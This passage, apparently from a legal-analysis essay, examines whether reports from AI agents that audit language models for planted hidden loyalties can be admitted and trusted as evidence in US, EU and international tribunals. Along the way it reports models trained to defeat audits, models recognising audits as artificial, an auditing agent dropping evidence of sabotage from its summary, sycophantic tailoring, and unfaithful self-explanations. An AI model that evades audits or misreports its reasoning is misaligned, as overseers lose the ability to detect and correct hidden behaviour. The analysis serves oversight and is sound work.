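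Validity as applied depends on details that a general study can't settle. The regulator might have a well-tested agent but give it a different autoencoder, let it steer the model harder than in the tests, or tell it what the regulator suspects. PCAST describes a DNA case that illustrates the last problem. Two experts who knew that a witness had implicated the suspect concluded that he could have contributed to a mixed sample. When researchers showed the same data to 17 other experts without telling them about the witness, only one agreed, and 12 excluded him.

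A regulator could guard against this by holding something like an identity parade. It would give the agent the disputed model and several comparison models without saying which is which, and ask whether each one favours State A. If the agent also accused two of the comparison models, the tribunal would learn more from that than from any published average. But the regulator would need comparison models that resemble the disputed one, and would probably have to get them from competing developers.

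These criteria apply to examiner agents only by analogy. In an addendum to the report, PCAST (2017) notes that it chose to focus solely on methods that compare features, such as the ridges of two fingerprints. An agent that looks for a hidden loyalty isn't comparing two samples.

### DNA software outside its tested range

Probabilistic genotyping is the closest precedent for validating a complicated program as a forensic examiner. When several people have touched a steering wheel, a DNA sample from it mixes their profiles, and an analyst often can't tell which parts belong to whom. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the mixed profile is if the suspect contributed than if he didn't.

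PCAST considered such programs a major improvement on human judgement, but in 2016 it accepted them only within a certain range. The two most widely used, STRmix and TrueAllele, appeared to be reliable for mixtures of three people if the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the intact DNA and there was enough DNA overall. There was little evidence outside that range. The published tests on four-person mixtures had used 7 and 17 different mixtures for TrueAllele, and 2 and 3 for STRmix, whereas validating an important test in medical genetics would typically take hundreds of samples. The programs' own developers had also done most of the studies.

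A program keeps producing numbers outside its tested range. In a New York murder case, analysts ran two DNA analysis programs on a tiny mixed sample from under the victim's fingernail. The programs gave different answers on whether the defendant's DNA could be part of it, and the judge excluded the evidence. They would still have disagreed on this sample even if both had performed perfectly on large three-person samples.

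An examiner agent would need a range of the same kind, stating the sizes and families of models, the types of behaviour and the degrees of concealment on which researchers had tested it. A range based on AuditBench's main results would cover variants of one 70-billion-weight model. The DNA laboratories knew which quantities made their problem harder, such as the number of people and the amount of DNA, and could prepare mixtures with any values of them. But nobody knows which properties of a language model make a hidden loyalty harder to find, so it's hard to say whether the disputed model is inside the tested range or far outside it.

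### From test models to the disputed one

The most basic doubt about planted-behaviour tests is that the behaviour is artificial, and the way it was planted may affect the result. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined this effect in *How to train your model organism*. They took 80 small models that earlier researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, for instance about whether to buy a car, and retrained them to follow the same rules by a gentler method. The originals had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation, and their reasoning no longer looked natural. Where the gentler training restored the most general knowledge and conversational ability, there was also the most improvement in how well the logit lens, a tool that reads a model's half-finished predictions, helped an agent recover the rule. In a second set of 19 models, the tool's success correlated at 0.76 with the model's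 score on a general-knowledge exam.

So crude training can make a tool look worse than it is. It can also make a tool look better, because training on invented documents sometimes leaves obvious traces of the planted behaviour in a model's activations. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a test model is still as capable and natural as the original, and they offer a way to repair one that isn't, by averaging its weights with the original's:

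new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

However, a smaller q also weakens the planted behaviour, and the repaired model still has a behaviour that somebody put there. The alternative is to test examiners on faults that arose by accident, such as the tendency of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to answer English prompts in Russian. Few such faults are well documented, and all of those are faults that somebody managed to find, so an examiner's score on them would probably be too high.

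A developer might also have trained its model to resist the audit. On the hardest AuditBench targets, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 percent. If this were the sensitivity, a finding with a 5 percent false-positive rate would raise the tribunal's estimate from 10 percent to 33 percent, rather than to 56 percent. The remedy is to have an independent team train test models to defeat the agent, and to report the sensitivity for those models separately. But publishing these models would let developers practice against them. PCAST wants test problems released after use so that other scientists can judge them. Each set could therefore be used only once, and the laboratory would have to keep paying for new ones.

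A model might not need such training if it can tell an audit from real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, whose automated auditor ran twenty times per model, cautions that the auditor's scores come from constructed scenarios that the model may recognise as artificial. Replaying real conversations would make the audit harder to recognise, but the regulator would have to obtain those conversations from the developer, and some would contain private information about users.

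Version changes are also a problem, and they have already caused trouble in forensic science. In 2015, Texas prosecutors asked laboratories to recalculate the statistics in some old DNA cases. In one case, the odds of a chance match went from 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 36 because the laboratories had changed how they calculated an older statistic for DNA mixtures. The state later listed more than 24,000 mixture cases. An examiner agent depends on a language model, a set of tools and often a judge model, and a company may update any of these within months. A regulator can freeze all of them and repeat the validation whenever one changes. But frozen agents soon fall behind the models they examine, and each validation means testing 59 clean models. The regulator must also preserve the exact version of the disputed model, since the developer may have replaced it by the time of the hearing.

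Results vary from run to run even when everything is held fixed. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports tests repeated without changes at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. For one model, repeating the test changed whether the answer was right on 8 percent of the questions.

The obvious remedy is to run the agent many times, but the relevant error rate is then that of the whole procedure. Suppose one run has a 5 percent false-positive rate, and the regulator makes 16 runs and reports a loyalty if any of them finds one. If the runs were independent, the chance of reporting a loyalty in a clean model would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56 percent. If the regulator instead required nine of the 16 runs to agree, the false-positive rate would fall below one in ten million, and the sensitivity would be 66 percent. The one-in-ten-million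 figure deserves as little trust as the FBI's 1 in 11 million, because the runs share the same agent and target, and a feature that misleads one run may well mislead most of the others. Two different agents can share errors too. A laboratory has to measure the rate for the nine-out-of-16 rule directly, which takes 16 times as much computation per model.

### Is any present rate "known"?

Daubert refers to a "known or potential" rate of error, and a regulator could reasonably argue that examiner agents already have one. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models, their agent and their scoring method, so either party can rerun the test and add clean models. Courts also hear from experts who have no measured error rate, and PCAST itself accepts that a surgeon may draw on experience to judge whether another doctor acted appropriately.

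The regulator could add that PCAST's standard is contested. The FBI (2016) objected that the council had invented its own criteria for validity without showing that scientists widely accept them. It also rejected the claim that the only way to establish validity as applied is to test how often an examiner gets the right answer, and said the claim contradicted a National Academy of Sciences report. The European Commission's procedure also doesn't require an error rate.

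The developer would answer that the surgeon comparison doesn't fit. Assessing a doctor's conduct takes professional judgement, whereas finding out how often innocent models show the same signs as guilty ones only requires counting, which hardly anyone has done so far. A "potential" error rate can be one that is uncertain, or one that a party could work out from existing data, but the term hardly covers a false-positive rate for which the only data come from two benign models. The FBI's objections don't help much either, because they concern who sets the standard and how examiners prove their competence, and a tribunal still can't calculate a likelihood ratio without a value for f.

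The developer has the better argument on false positives. The regulator has some evidence on sensitivity, but a careful expert would present the 58 percent figure only with its conditions, which are that the agent used its best tool, had up to ten guesses, and was tested on variants of one open model.

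## Will a tribunal accept an AI's finding without a human expert?

A careful expert would state those conditions, but a regulator might try to submit the agent's report without calling any expert. US federal courts have no clear rule for that case. When an expert witness uses AI to form an opinion, the judge checks the AI under Rule 702 as part of the expert's method. If no expert testifies, Rule 702 may not cover the AI's output, as Furman explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026).

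The committee that drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence, chaired by federal judge Jesse Furman, saw two ways for a party to get round Rule 702. The party can file a certificate that a reliable electronic process produced the record, which authenticates it without a live witness. Or it can call somebody who ran the system but doesn't know how it works. In the State A case, a technician could truthfully swear that she started the agent on Monday morning and that it had produced this report by the afternoon, but the judge would still know nothing about whether the model favours State A.

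### Rule 707 and its critics

The committee proposed to close the gap with a new Rule 707. The August 2025 draft, which National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) reproduces almost in full, applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert witness. If Rule 702 would govern the same evidence from a witness, the court could admit the evidence only if it met that rule's four conditions. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee gave the example of an AI diagnostic report that a patient offers to prove that a doctor missed something.

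The draft would have applied the existing standard for expert testimony to machine output even when a party offered it without an expert. The committee voted 8 to 1 to publish it, and its parent body agreed in June 2025. The Justice Department cast the only vote against publication both times, according to the National Law Review and Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025).

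Public commenters were much less keen. Of the 59 written comments submitted by the February 2026 deadline, Furman counts three that supported the rule without reservation, 27 that supported it with changes and 27 that opposed it.

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, warned that the rule could impose expert standards on location data and surveillance footage, which courts admit routinely. Others worried about the cost of hiring specialists to analyze complex systems, a cost that a large company can bear more easily than an injured customer can.

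The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, liked the rule's aim but expected its text to encourage unreliable evidence. Several other commenters similarly feared that a rule about AI evidence offered without an expert would become a way to get such evidence admitted. The committee later replied in its draft note, the official commentary that accompanies a rule, that a party ordinarily could not meet the standards without an expert.

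The Justice Department opposes Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee that courts had not yet seen parties offer AI conclusions without an expert. She argued that if a party did so, the judge could already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives judges control over how parties present evidence.

The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, saying that this was already happening, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that defenders were seeing such evidence. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued that under current law a judge could admit a program's analytical conclusions through a lay witness without any Rule 702 scrutiny, which she considered untenable. Roth's point seems the stronger one for a developer facing an examiner's report, because the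 judge could choose whether to require an expert and the developer wouldn't know the decision until the hearing.

Owens and Roth both drew a useful distinction between copying data and interpreting it, using the example of Cellebrite, a company whose software copies the contents of phones. A plain copy of a phone may not need an expert. But if a program infers from the copied messages who the owner's key contacts are, it is doing an analyst's work, and somebody should have to show that it does so reliably. An examiner agent's report contains both kinds of material.

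| Part of the State A report | Would a human need expertise to testify to it? | Likely position under Rule 707 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of the model's answers to an official and a student | No, anyone who typed the questions could | Outside |
| Chart showing when a feature was active | Arguably, since a trained autoencoder defines the feature | Disputed |
| A judge model's count of slanted answers | Probably, if the count relies on the judge model's opinion | Inside |
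| The label "interests of State A" | Yes | Inside |
| "This model has a hidden loyalty to State A" | Yes | Inside |

The transcripts are an odd case because an AI model wrote half of each. But the regulator offers them as examples of the conduct in dispute, much as it might offer a company's letters to its customers, and isn't asking the judge to believe what the target model wrote.

### The redraft of May 2026

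The committee met in May 2026 and rewrote the rule instead of approving it. The new draft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", using a definition from a 2020 statute, and drops the exemption for simple instruments. It requires a party to give the other side reasonable notice. It also excludes facts that a court can accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps.

The committee disagreed mainly over whether to require an expert, and its reporter, Daniel Capra, had prepared three versions of the rule. One required an expert to show the judge that the evidence was reliable. Another also required the expert to testify at trial, which would have made the rule almost the same as Rule 702. Members preferred the third, under which a party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but "in exceptional circumstances"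 the court may rely on other proof. Examples in the draft note include validation tests and objective studies with a low rate of error.

That exception is the only part of the draft that would let a regulator submit an examiner agent's finding without an expert. No examiner agent is currently close to qualifying for it, because the published tests include hardly any clean models. The drafters seem to have had in mind a more established technology that several laboratories have tested on thousands of known samples.

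Even in the ordinary case, an expert might not appear before the jury. Roth noted that the draft uses the word "providing" for the expert. She took this to be deliberate, since experts' opinions sometimes reach a judge by affidavit in Daubert hearings. A regulator could therefore satisfy the judge with a sworn statement and then show the jury only the agent's report. The draft note suggests that the judge consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it.

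### The draft note applied to an examiner agent

The note also lists what a court would usually consider. The list has no legal force, but a judge could use it today when applying Rule 702 to an expert who relies on an agent.

It begins with inputs, including whether a system's training data represent the population in the case. For a face-matching program, that means people of different ages and skin colours. An examiner agent has at least three sets of inputs: the text its language model learned from, the different selection its autoencoder learned from, and the questions the agent wrote for the target. The questions are the easiest to check and may matter most. The allegation in the State A case is about advice to foreign officials, so the questions should resemble what such officials really ask. An agent could easily write 200 questions that no such official would ask.

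The court would next ask whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case. The regulator could point out that AuditBench includes tests for secret geopolitical loyalties. The developer could answer that those tests covered variants of only one open model. The note doesn't define "sufficiently similar", so the judge would decide how much that limitation matters.

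An examiner agent could keep better records than most human experts, because software can automatically save every prompt, tool call and result. A court would review what the system keeps and deletes, and whether others can reproduce or audit its output. Two honest runs may end differently, so it makes more sense to replay the saved tool calls on the same version of the target and compare the figures than to run the agent again. This only works if the regulator has kept all its runs, including those that found nothing. In an EU evaluation, the regulator's log might be the only one, because the Commission can make the provider switch off its own logging.

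The note also covers whether bodies independent of the system's developer have evaluated it, and whether those bodies and the opposing party can get access to it, for instance through research licences. Sheshadri and colleagues released the AuditBench agent, so anyone can test it. A regulator might prefer to keep its own agent secret so that model developers can't train models to defeat it, and companies that sell forensic AI are often reluctant to reveal their methods. Either kind of secrecy would count against the evidence. A court could reduce the problem by letting the model developer's outside experts use the agent under a confidentiality order.

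A closely related question is whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why the process works, comparable to what a human expert would disclose. For an examiner agent, the disclosure has to include its instructions. The AuditBench agent's instructions tell it that the target has a planted behaviour, and a developer who never saw them might wonder why the agent was so sure there was something to find.

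An examiner agent does worst on explanation. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the note advises courts to find in most cases that the party hasn't shown the method to be reliable. Nobody can fully explain how the language model behind an examiner agent reaches a conclusion. The agent's research log gives some explanation, but the agent wrote it. Under the note, a party can still show reliability if an expert describes how the system was trained and shows, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. The regulator would then need to look for clean models again.

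The committee mentions "function creep", the use of a process for unintended purposes, as a general problem with AI evidence. A regulator using a safety team's agent to prove a violation would be an example.

### What happened in October 2026

The committee didn't release the May draft for another round of comments. It decided to hear from technical experts and practising lawyers first, at an autumn meeting that would also consider a rule on deepfakes. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a group that represents companies and their defence lawyers, wrote in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* that the meeting was to consider whether the two rules were necessary and, if so, how to write them.

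*Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that panellists in Boston on 15 October had trouble distinguishing "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Courts would need that distinction to know when Rule 707 applies. An examiner agent as a whole would count as AI under any sensible definition, but its parts would be harder to classify, such as a short program that the agent wrote to count how often a feature was active.

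Baker Botts also says the committee appears split, possibly because only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had encountered a deepfake challenge. That survey asked about faked evidence, so it doesn't show how often parties offer AI conclusions without an expert. By early November, Overley (2026) wrote in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Both accounts come from outside the committee, and neither reports a vote to abandon the rule.

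In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible date for any version of Rule 707 more than three years away. The committee's timetable for the deepfake rule suggests a similar wait. If the committee had published that rule in the summer of 2026, it would have taken effect in December 2028 at the earliest. On the same schedule, publishing Rule 707 in the summer of 2027 would mean December 2029 at the earliest. Until then, a regulator that offers an agent's report without an expert depends on how an individual judge interprets rules that weren't written for such reports.

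### What a sponsoring expert adds

It is safer for the regulator to call a sponsoring expert. Rule 702 then clearly applies, the judge can ask her about the method, and the developer can question her. How much she adds beyond that depends on what she has done herself, as courts have found with experts who relied on other people's work or on chatbots.

In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), a laboratory analyst who had tested suspected drugs left the laboratory before the trial. The state called another analyst, who had done none of the tests and based his opinion on her notes. The Supreme Court held that because her statements supported his opinion only if they were true, the state was in effect using them as evidence of what they asserted. A criminal defendant has the right to confront the person who made such a statement if it is testimonial, which roughly means that the person made it with a prosecution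 in mind. The Court left the Arizona courts to decide whether the absent analyst's statements were testimonial.

Federal Rule 703 lets experts rely on inadmissible material if others in their field would reasonably do so. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) read *Smith* as implying that an expert's reliance on a testimonial report could violate the defendant's right, even if the jury never sees the report. Lower courts disagree, though Furman reports that most seem to have adopted the stricter reading. His committee put off any change to Rule 703 because it expects the Supreme Court to settle the matter.

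*Smith* probably wouldn't keep out an examiner agent's report. The right to confrontation belongs to criminal defendants, most cases about AI rules will be civil or administrative, and the decision concerned a statement by a person. It could matter if a prosecutor charged a developer with a crime and the researcher who ran the agent didn't testify, because her notes on which runs she discarded are a person's statements. The Court's reasoning is also useful more widely. A sponsor who testifies that the model is loyal to State A because the agent found that it is has only repeated the agent's finding.

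In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a dispute over a family trust in a New York court, a damages expert had checked his calculations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. He couldn't remember what he had typed, and he couldn't explain how Copilot worked or which sources it had used. The judge put an investment question to Copilot on different computers and got answers ranging from about $948,000 to a little over $951,000. He ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, and that the court should hold a hearing under the *Frye* standard of general acceptance before admitting it.

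Those answers differed by only about 0.3 percent, which might not have mattered if the expert had been able to explain the difference. A sponsor with a complete log of an examiner agent's work would start in a much better position than he did.

In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a federal judge excluded a well-credentialed expert's sworn declaration because it cited two articles that didn't exist. Minnesota had submitted the declaration to defend its election deepfake law. The expert, Jeff Hancock, is a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology, and he had used GPT-4o while drafting it. The judge didn't object to using AI for research, but she expected an expert to check its output, and she refused to let the state file a corrected version. Anyone can check a citation in a few minutes. A made-up figure in an agent's report would be harder to catch, so a sponsor who missed it would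 be easier to excuse, but the tribunal would still have no more reason to trust that sponsor.

The sponsor should also expect to hand over the agent's instructions. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a federal magistrate judge treated an expert's AI prompts as part of her methodology and ordered her side to produce them, according to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026). The order is on hold while the district judge reviews it.

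The same article describes an engineer whom the manufacturer 3M had hired as an expert in a case about a fatal explosion. During his deposition, he produced some 350 pages of ChatGPT history, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury later assigned 3M 30 percent of the fault, though nobody can tell how much the chat history affected that decision. If a regulator instructed its agent to "find evidence that this model favours State A", the prompt would be similarly one-sided. Asking whether the model treats officials from different states differently would take no more effort and would be far easier to defend.

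### Can one person check thousands of steps?

An examiner agent may take more steps than any sponsor could check. The AuditBench agent writes about 25,000 tokens in a run, so sixteen runs would come to roughly 300,000 words. A sponsor would need about 20 hours to read them at an ordinary pace, not counting the results the agent's tools returned. That is tedious but possible, but larger audits are too much for one person to read. The test with the overt saboteurs produced about 2,100 transcripts, which would take 175 hours at five minutes each.

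A reviewer who reads only a random sample of the agent's tool calls could easily miss a mistake that decides the finding. Suppose the agent made 5,000 calls and the finding depends on a mistake in one of them, such as a test in which it swapped the official's answers with the student's. A random sample of 200 calls would have only a 4 percent chance of including that one.

She would do better to start from the conclusion and work backwards. If the reported finding is that suppressing a feature reduces the share of slanted answers from 31 to 8 percent, she can find the calls that produced those figures, read many of the answers herself and repeat the experiment. Most of the 5,000 calls will be dead ends that the finding doesn't depend on.

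Working backwards covers only the evidence that the agent chose to use. An agent could lose evidence in a developer's favour, such as 40 conversations in which the model advised an official against State A's interests, just as the agent in the saboteur test lost evidence of sabotage when it wrote its summary. The sponsor therefore also needs to search the unused material for results that contradict the finding. She could sort the transcripts by score, read both ends of the list, and then read a random sample of the rest. The sample is likely to reveal anything common, though it could easily miss a single mistake.

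An expert who has done all this doesn't need to ask the tribunal to trust the agent. She can testify that she put 200 paired questions to the model herself and found a difference. The agent saved her weeks of working out which experiments were worth doing, but her results would be just as good if it had chosen those experiments by luck.

If she can repeat only some of the work, she should vouch only for that part. She might confirm the difference in the answers but add that the agent assigned the feature label and that she has no independent reason to accept it. A judge could then admit the evidence of the difference and exclude the label.

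### Tribunals without an admissibility test

All of this assumes a judge who decides what evidence the jury may see. The European Commission both investigates and decides, without a jury, and EU law has no equivalent of Rule 702. In *Dalmine* (2007), an appeal over a steel-tube cartel, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the Commission's evidence is subject to free evaluation, with reliability as the only criterion. The AI Act is a different law, but the same court will hear appeals against fines under it and seems likely to take the same approach.

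The Commission could therefore rely on an examiner agent's report that no human expert had signed, and the developer couldn't have it excluded on that ground alone. The developer's protection is procedural. Article 94 of the AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's 2019 regulation on product checks. Under Article 18 of that regulation, an authority must state the exact grounds for any measure and hear the company beforehand, allowing it at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case, the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must follow the more specific rules in the AI Act and its own procedural regulation, which provide for preliminary findings and a longer deadline to respond.

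The duty to give exact grounds may partly serve the same purpose as Rule 702 in the United States. A decision that rested on "the agent concluded that the model is loyal to State A" would give the developer almost nothing to answer and the court almost nothing to review. To state its grounds properly, the Commission would have to set out the questions, answers and comparisons, which its staff would first have to understand. But it has no obligation to do this before it starts to believe the finding. A US judge is supposed to test the method before the jury hears the result, whereas the Commission officials who ordered the examination also decide how much weight to give it.

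International courts also weigh evidence freely, but they treat some kinds with caution. In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, the International Court of Justice said it would be wary of material prepared specially for the case and material from a single source. It preferred evidence from people with direct knowledge. If one government accused another of planting a loyalty in a widely used model, a report from the accuser's own examiner agent would be both specially prepared and from a single source.

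The same court also wants scientists to appear as witnesses. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Argentina and Uruguay had their scientific experts address the court as members of their legal teams. The judges said it would have been more useful to hear them as expert witnesses, because the other side and the court could then have questioned them. So a state that submitted an agent's report without a human expert to sponsor it would probably get it into the file, but shouldn't expect the judges to give it much weight.

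### Lead, corroboration or sole proof

How much a tribunal needs from an examiner agent depends on what other evidence it has. A finding used only as a lead needs very little support, because neither Rule 702 nor the draft Rule 707 governs what prompts a regulator to open an investigation. In the State A case, the regulator could use the report to decide which documents to request, such as records of where the developer got its training data about State A. If those records show that a supplier with ties to State A's government provided thousands of slanted examples, the regulator can build its case on the records without relying on the agent.

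The developer has to spend time and money answering a false lead. The lead does more harm if the Commission also relies on it for interim measures, because a finding good enough to justify a request for documents may not be good enough to keep a product off the market.

The agent's finding can corroborate other evidence for the same conclusion. Suppose three foreign ministries have complained about the model's advice, and the agent, which knew nothing of the complaints, reports that the model's answers are slanted when officials ask about trade. The complaints and the finding make each other more believable. If the regulator had included the complaints in the agent's instructions, the agent might simply have repeated them, in which case its finding would add no independent support.

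US and EU courts treat corroboration differently. A US judge has to decide whether each expert opinion is reliable enough to admit, and strong complaints from diplomats don't excuse a weak method. In Commission cases, the EU courts look at the evidence as a whole, so a finding that would prove little alone can still contribute. The EU approach makes more sense for a weak but genuine signal, but it also makes it easier for a poor finding to pass unexamined because everyone already believes the complaints.

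Written reports alone can be enough proof in some tribunals. In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), the US Supreme Court allowed a federal agency to deny disability benefits based on written medical reports, although the doctors never testified and the claimant's own doctor disagreed with them. But those doctors had examined the claimant, and he hadn't used his right to summon them for questioning. EU competition law is stricter with one kind of interested source, an alleged cartel member who accuses the others. If several of them deny the accusation, it isn't adequate proof without other evidence.

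If anyone can reproduce a model's slant by asking it paired questions, its answers are also evidence, so the tribunal doesn't have to rely on the agent's finding alone. The case is harder when the model's loyalty depends on a trigger that nobody has found. The model answers every question the sponsor tries fairly, and the only evidence against it is a group of features that the agent interprets as allegiance to State A. An AI examiner would be most useful to a regulator in this case, but a tribunal that fined the developer would be relying on an interpretation that no witness could confirm.

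## Can an AI examiner be cross-examined?

If no other witness can confirm the agent's interpretation, the developer's lawyer will want to question the agent. A sponsoring expert can explain what she checked, but it was the agent that interpreted a group of features as allegiance to State A. If the lawyer asks why those features don't just reflect deference to officials, she can only read out the agent's reasons or supply her own.

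### What the questions are for

A lawyer questions a witness to find out whether she is lying, misread what she saw, misremembers it, or means something different from what the tribunal understood. Roth, in *Machine Testimony* (2017), calls these dangers insincerity, misperception, memory loss and ambiguity. Suppose a former employee testifies that the disputed model "was loyal to State A". She may hold a grudge against the developer, or she may have misread a test result two years ago. Or she may mean only that the model was polite about State A, which a single question would reveal.

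An expert has to defend her reasoning as well. In the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing on Proposed Amendments* (2026), a collection of written submissions, the federal defender Nicole Owens writes that a lawyer can ask an expert about her assumptions, her choice of method, its limits, and how she applied general principles to the facts. Kaitlyn Stone, a litigator, adds the data the expert prioritized and the alternatives she rejected. Stone worries that a machine's process can be reliable in general while the opponent has no way to challenge how it reached a particular conclusion.

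An examiner agent can go wrong in all of these ways. A tool may return activations from the wrong layer. An agent that summarises thousands of transcripts may lose the important ones, as happened in the test with the overt saboteurs. Insincerity seems less likely, since an agent has no job to protect, but Stone told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that some models learn what a user wants to hear and tailor their answers to it (*Transcript of Proceedings*, 2026). An agent that did this for a regulator would mislead the tribunal, whether or not this counted as lying.

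### The committee's substitutes and Roth's tests

The US committee that drafts evidence rules took the position in May 2026 that an AI process "cannot be cross-examined", as Furman reports. For that reason, it thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output. That rule keeps out many second-hand statements so that the person who made them has to come to court and answer questions, and no rule can bring a program to court in that sense. The committee's draft Rule 707 relies on reliability conditions instead. In the draft note, the committee adds some ways for an opponent to attack the output at trial:

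- reports and data that undermine it;
- testimony from the opponent's own expert;
- earlier outputs that are inconsistent with it, or evidence that contradicts it on a specific point;
- a warning from the judge that machines make mistakes.

The developer in the State A case could use all of these. It might discover that the same agent had cleared the same model in March. The committee compares this to an existing rule that lets a party attack the credibility of an absent speaker as if he had testified. But it concedes that the inability to cross-examine remains a concern, and the warning is a weak remedy. Stone objects that the warning gives jurors no way to test the conclusion, and Roth has told the committee that it can't replace scrutiny of the process.

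Roth begins her own proposals with the case of Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado, whom the United States charged with illegal re-entry. He said that officers had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. An officer had entered her GPS coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a labelled marker north of the border. The appeals court held that the marker was not hearsay, although it would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had placed it by hand. Roth argues that such a machine is a source with its own credibility. Its programmers influenced the output but are not the only source of it, so questioning them may not be enough. A machine's output can be false by design, too imprecise to interpret correctly, or the result of faulty analysis. Roth calls these risks "black box dangers".

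Roth doesn't want courts to exclude all risky machines, partly because people turned to machines to escape the failings of human witnesses. She would test machines in other ways. Before trial, the opponent could run the machine with different inputs or assumptions, which she compares to putting hypothetical questions to a human expert. The party offering the evidence would disclose the machine's earlier outputs on the same subject, much as prosecutors must disclose certain earlier statements by their witnesses. It would also disclose the source code if the opponent needed it. Roth also suggests that people with competing interests should help choose a program's assumptions during its design. In a later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, she finds the same weakness in the law on information from animals and absent speakers, whose errors cross-examination can't expose either.

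The May draft note's points about research licences and disclosure to the opponent follow suggestions Roth made in January. Roth's tests can serve the purpose of cross-examination, which is to find errors, even if the committee is right that nobody can cross-examine an AI process in the traditional sense.

### Questioning the agent in the hearing room

An examiner agent, unlike Google Earth, can answer questions in English, so someone will surely propose connecting it to a screen in the hearing room and letting the developer's lawyer ask why it reported a loyalty.

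A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so after an investigation the agent has no memory of it beyond the log that the software saved. Before a lawyer can question the agent, a technician has to start the same model again and give it the log to read. Reading the same text makes the model recompute much the same activations, so it might be able to report something that a human reader of the log would miss. But the lawyer already has the log, which contains most of what the model could say about the investigation.

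An AI examiner's account of its own reasons may be wrong. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful account of its reasoning would include the hint. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25 percent of these cases and in DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

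Both models are now well out of date, and a newer one may give a fuller account. The 2026 work by Haklay and colleagues is still a reason for caution, because Claude Opus 4.1 denied knowing a circuit that it then roughly described. A lawyer who asked an examiner agent whether it had read about secret loyalties before would have no reason to rely on a denial.

A hint can sway a model's answer to a multiple-choice question without leaving any written trace, but an agent in a long investigation has to use tools to measure the target's answers, and the log records that work. The log is therefore good evidence of what the agent did and what results it received. It is much weaker evidence of why the agent chose "loyalty" over "deference", because a hint in its instructions could have influenced that choice without the agent mentioning it.

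An agent may also change its answer under pressure from a lawyer. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban and colleagues had language models answer a question, challenged the answer, and asked for a final one. The models changed their answers 46 percent of the time on average, and their final answers were less accurate than their first. Those models are even older than the ones in the hint experiment, and today's may be steadier. But a lawyer can challenge an agent as often as he likes, and the agent may eventually withdraw a correct finding.

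The value of a retraction as evidence depends on how often the agent retracts correct findings and how often it retracts false ones. If the two rates are equal, a retraction is not evidence either way. Suppose the finding has raised the probability of the allegation to 56 percent, and tests show that the agent retracts 40 percent of its correct findings and 60 percent of its false ones under challenge. The probability then falls to 46 percent if the agent retracts this finding and rises to 66 percent if it does not.

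The same model can also answer the same question differently in another session, so any single answer is only one sample. The developer's lawyer could ask fifty new sessions whether the agent had considered deference as an explanation, then read out the most damaging reply. The regulator's lawyer could do the same and choose a more helpful reply. If a tribunal allows such questions, it should fix their wording and the number of sessions beforehand and look at all the replies.

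The agent's answers can still be useful as leads. If it says it ruled out deference at step 212, the lawyer can check that step in the log, and a contradiction would show that the agent's explanations are unreliable. If it says that by "loyalty" it means slanted advice on trade, both sides at least have a narrower claim to test. But its answers can't prove that it reached the finding for the reasons it now gives, and the finding could still be correct even if the agent withdrew it.

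### Tests that no human witness could take

A lawyer can have an AI agent redo its analysis with one exhibit removed, which isn't possible with a human expert who has already seen it. This only works if somebody has saved the model version, the instructions, the tools and every result.

The developer can start with the log, comparing each figure in the report with the tool result it came from and checking where "State A" first appears in the agent's notes. If the agent wrote "possible loyalty to State A" before running any tests, the idea came from its instructions or its training, and the lawyer can ask what evidence, if any, would have changed its conclusion.

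The developer can also restart the agent from any step by loading the log up to that point, and can repeat this many times. Suppose the agent reports the loyalty in 45 of 50 runs that start just after step 40, but in only ten of 50 that start just before it. What happened at step 40 largely decided the outcome, so that is the step to read closely. A restarted agent soon asks questions whose answers aren't in the log, so the target model and the tools must also be running.

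To find out how much one piece of evidence mattered, the developer can remove it and measure

effect = share of runs that report the loyalty with it − share that report it without it

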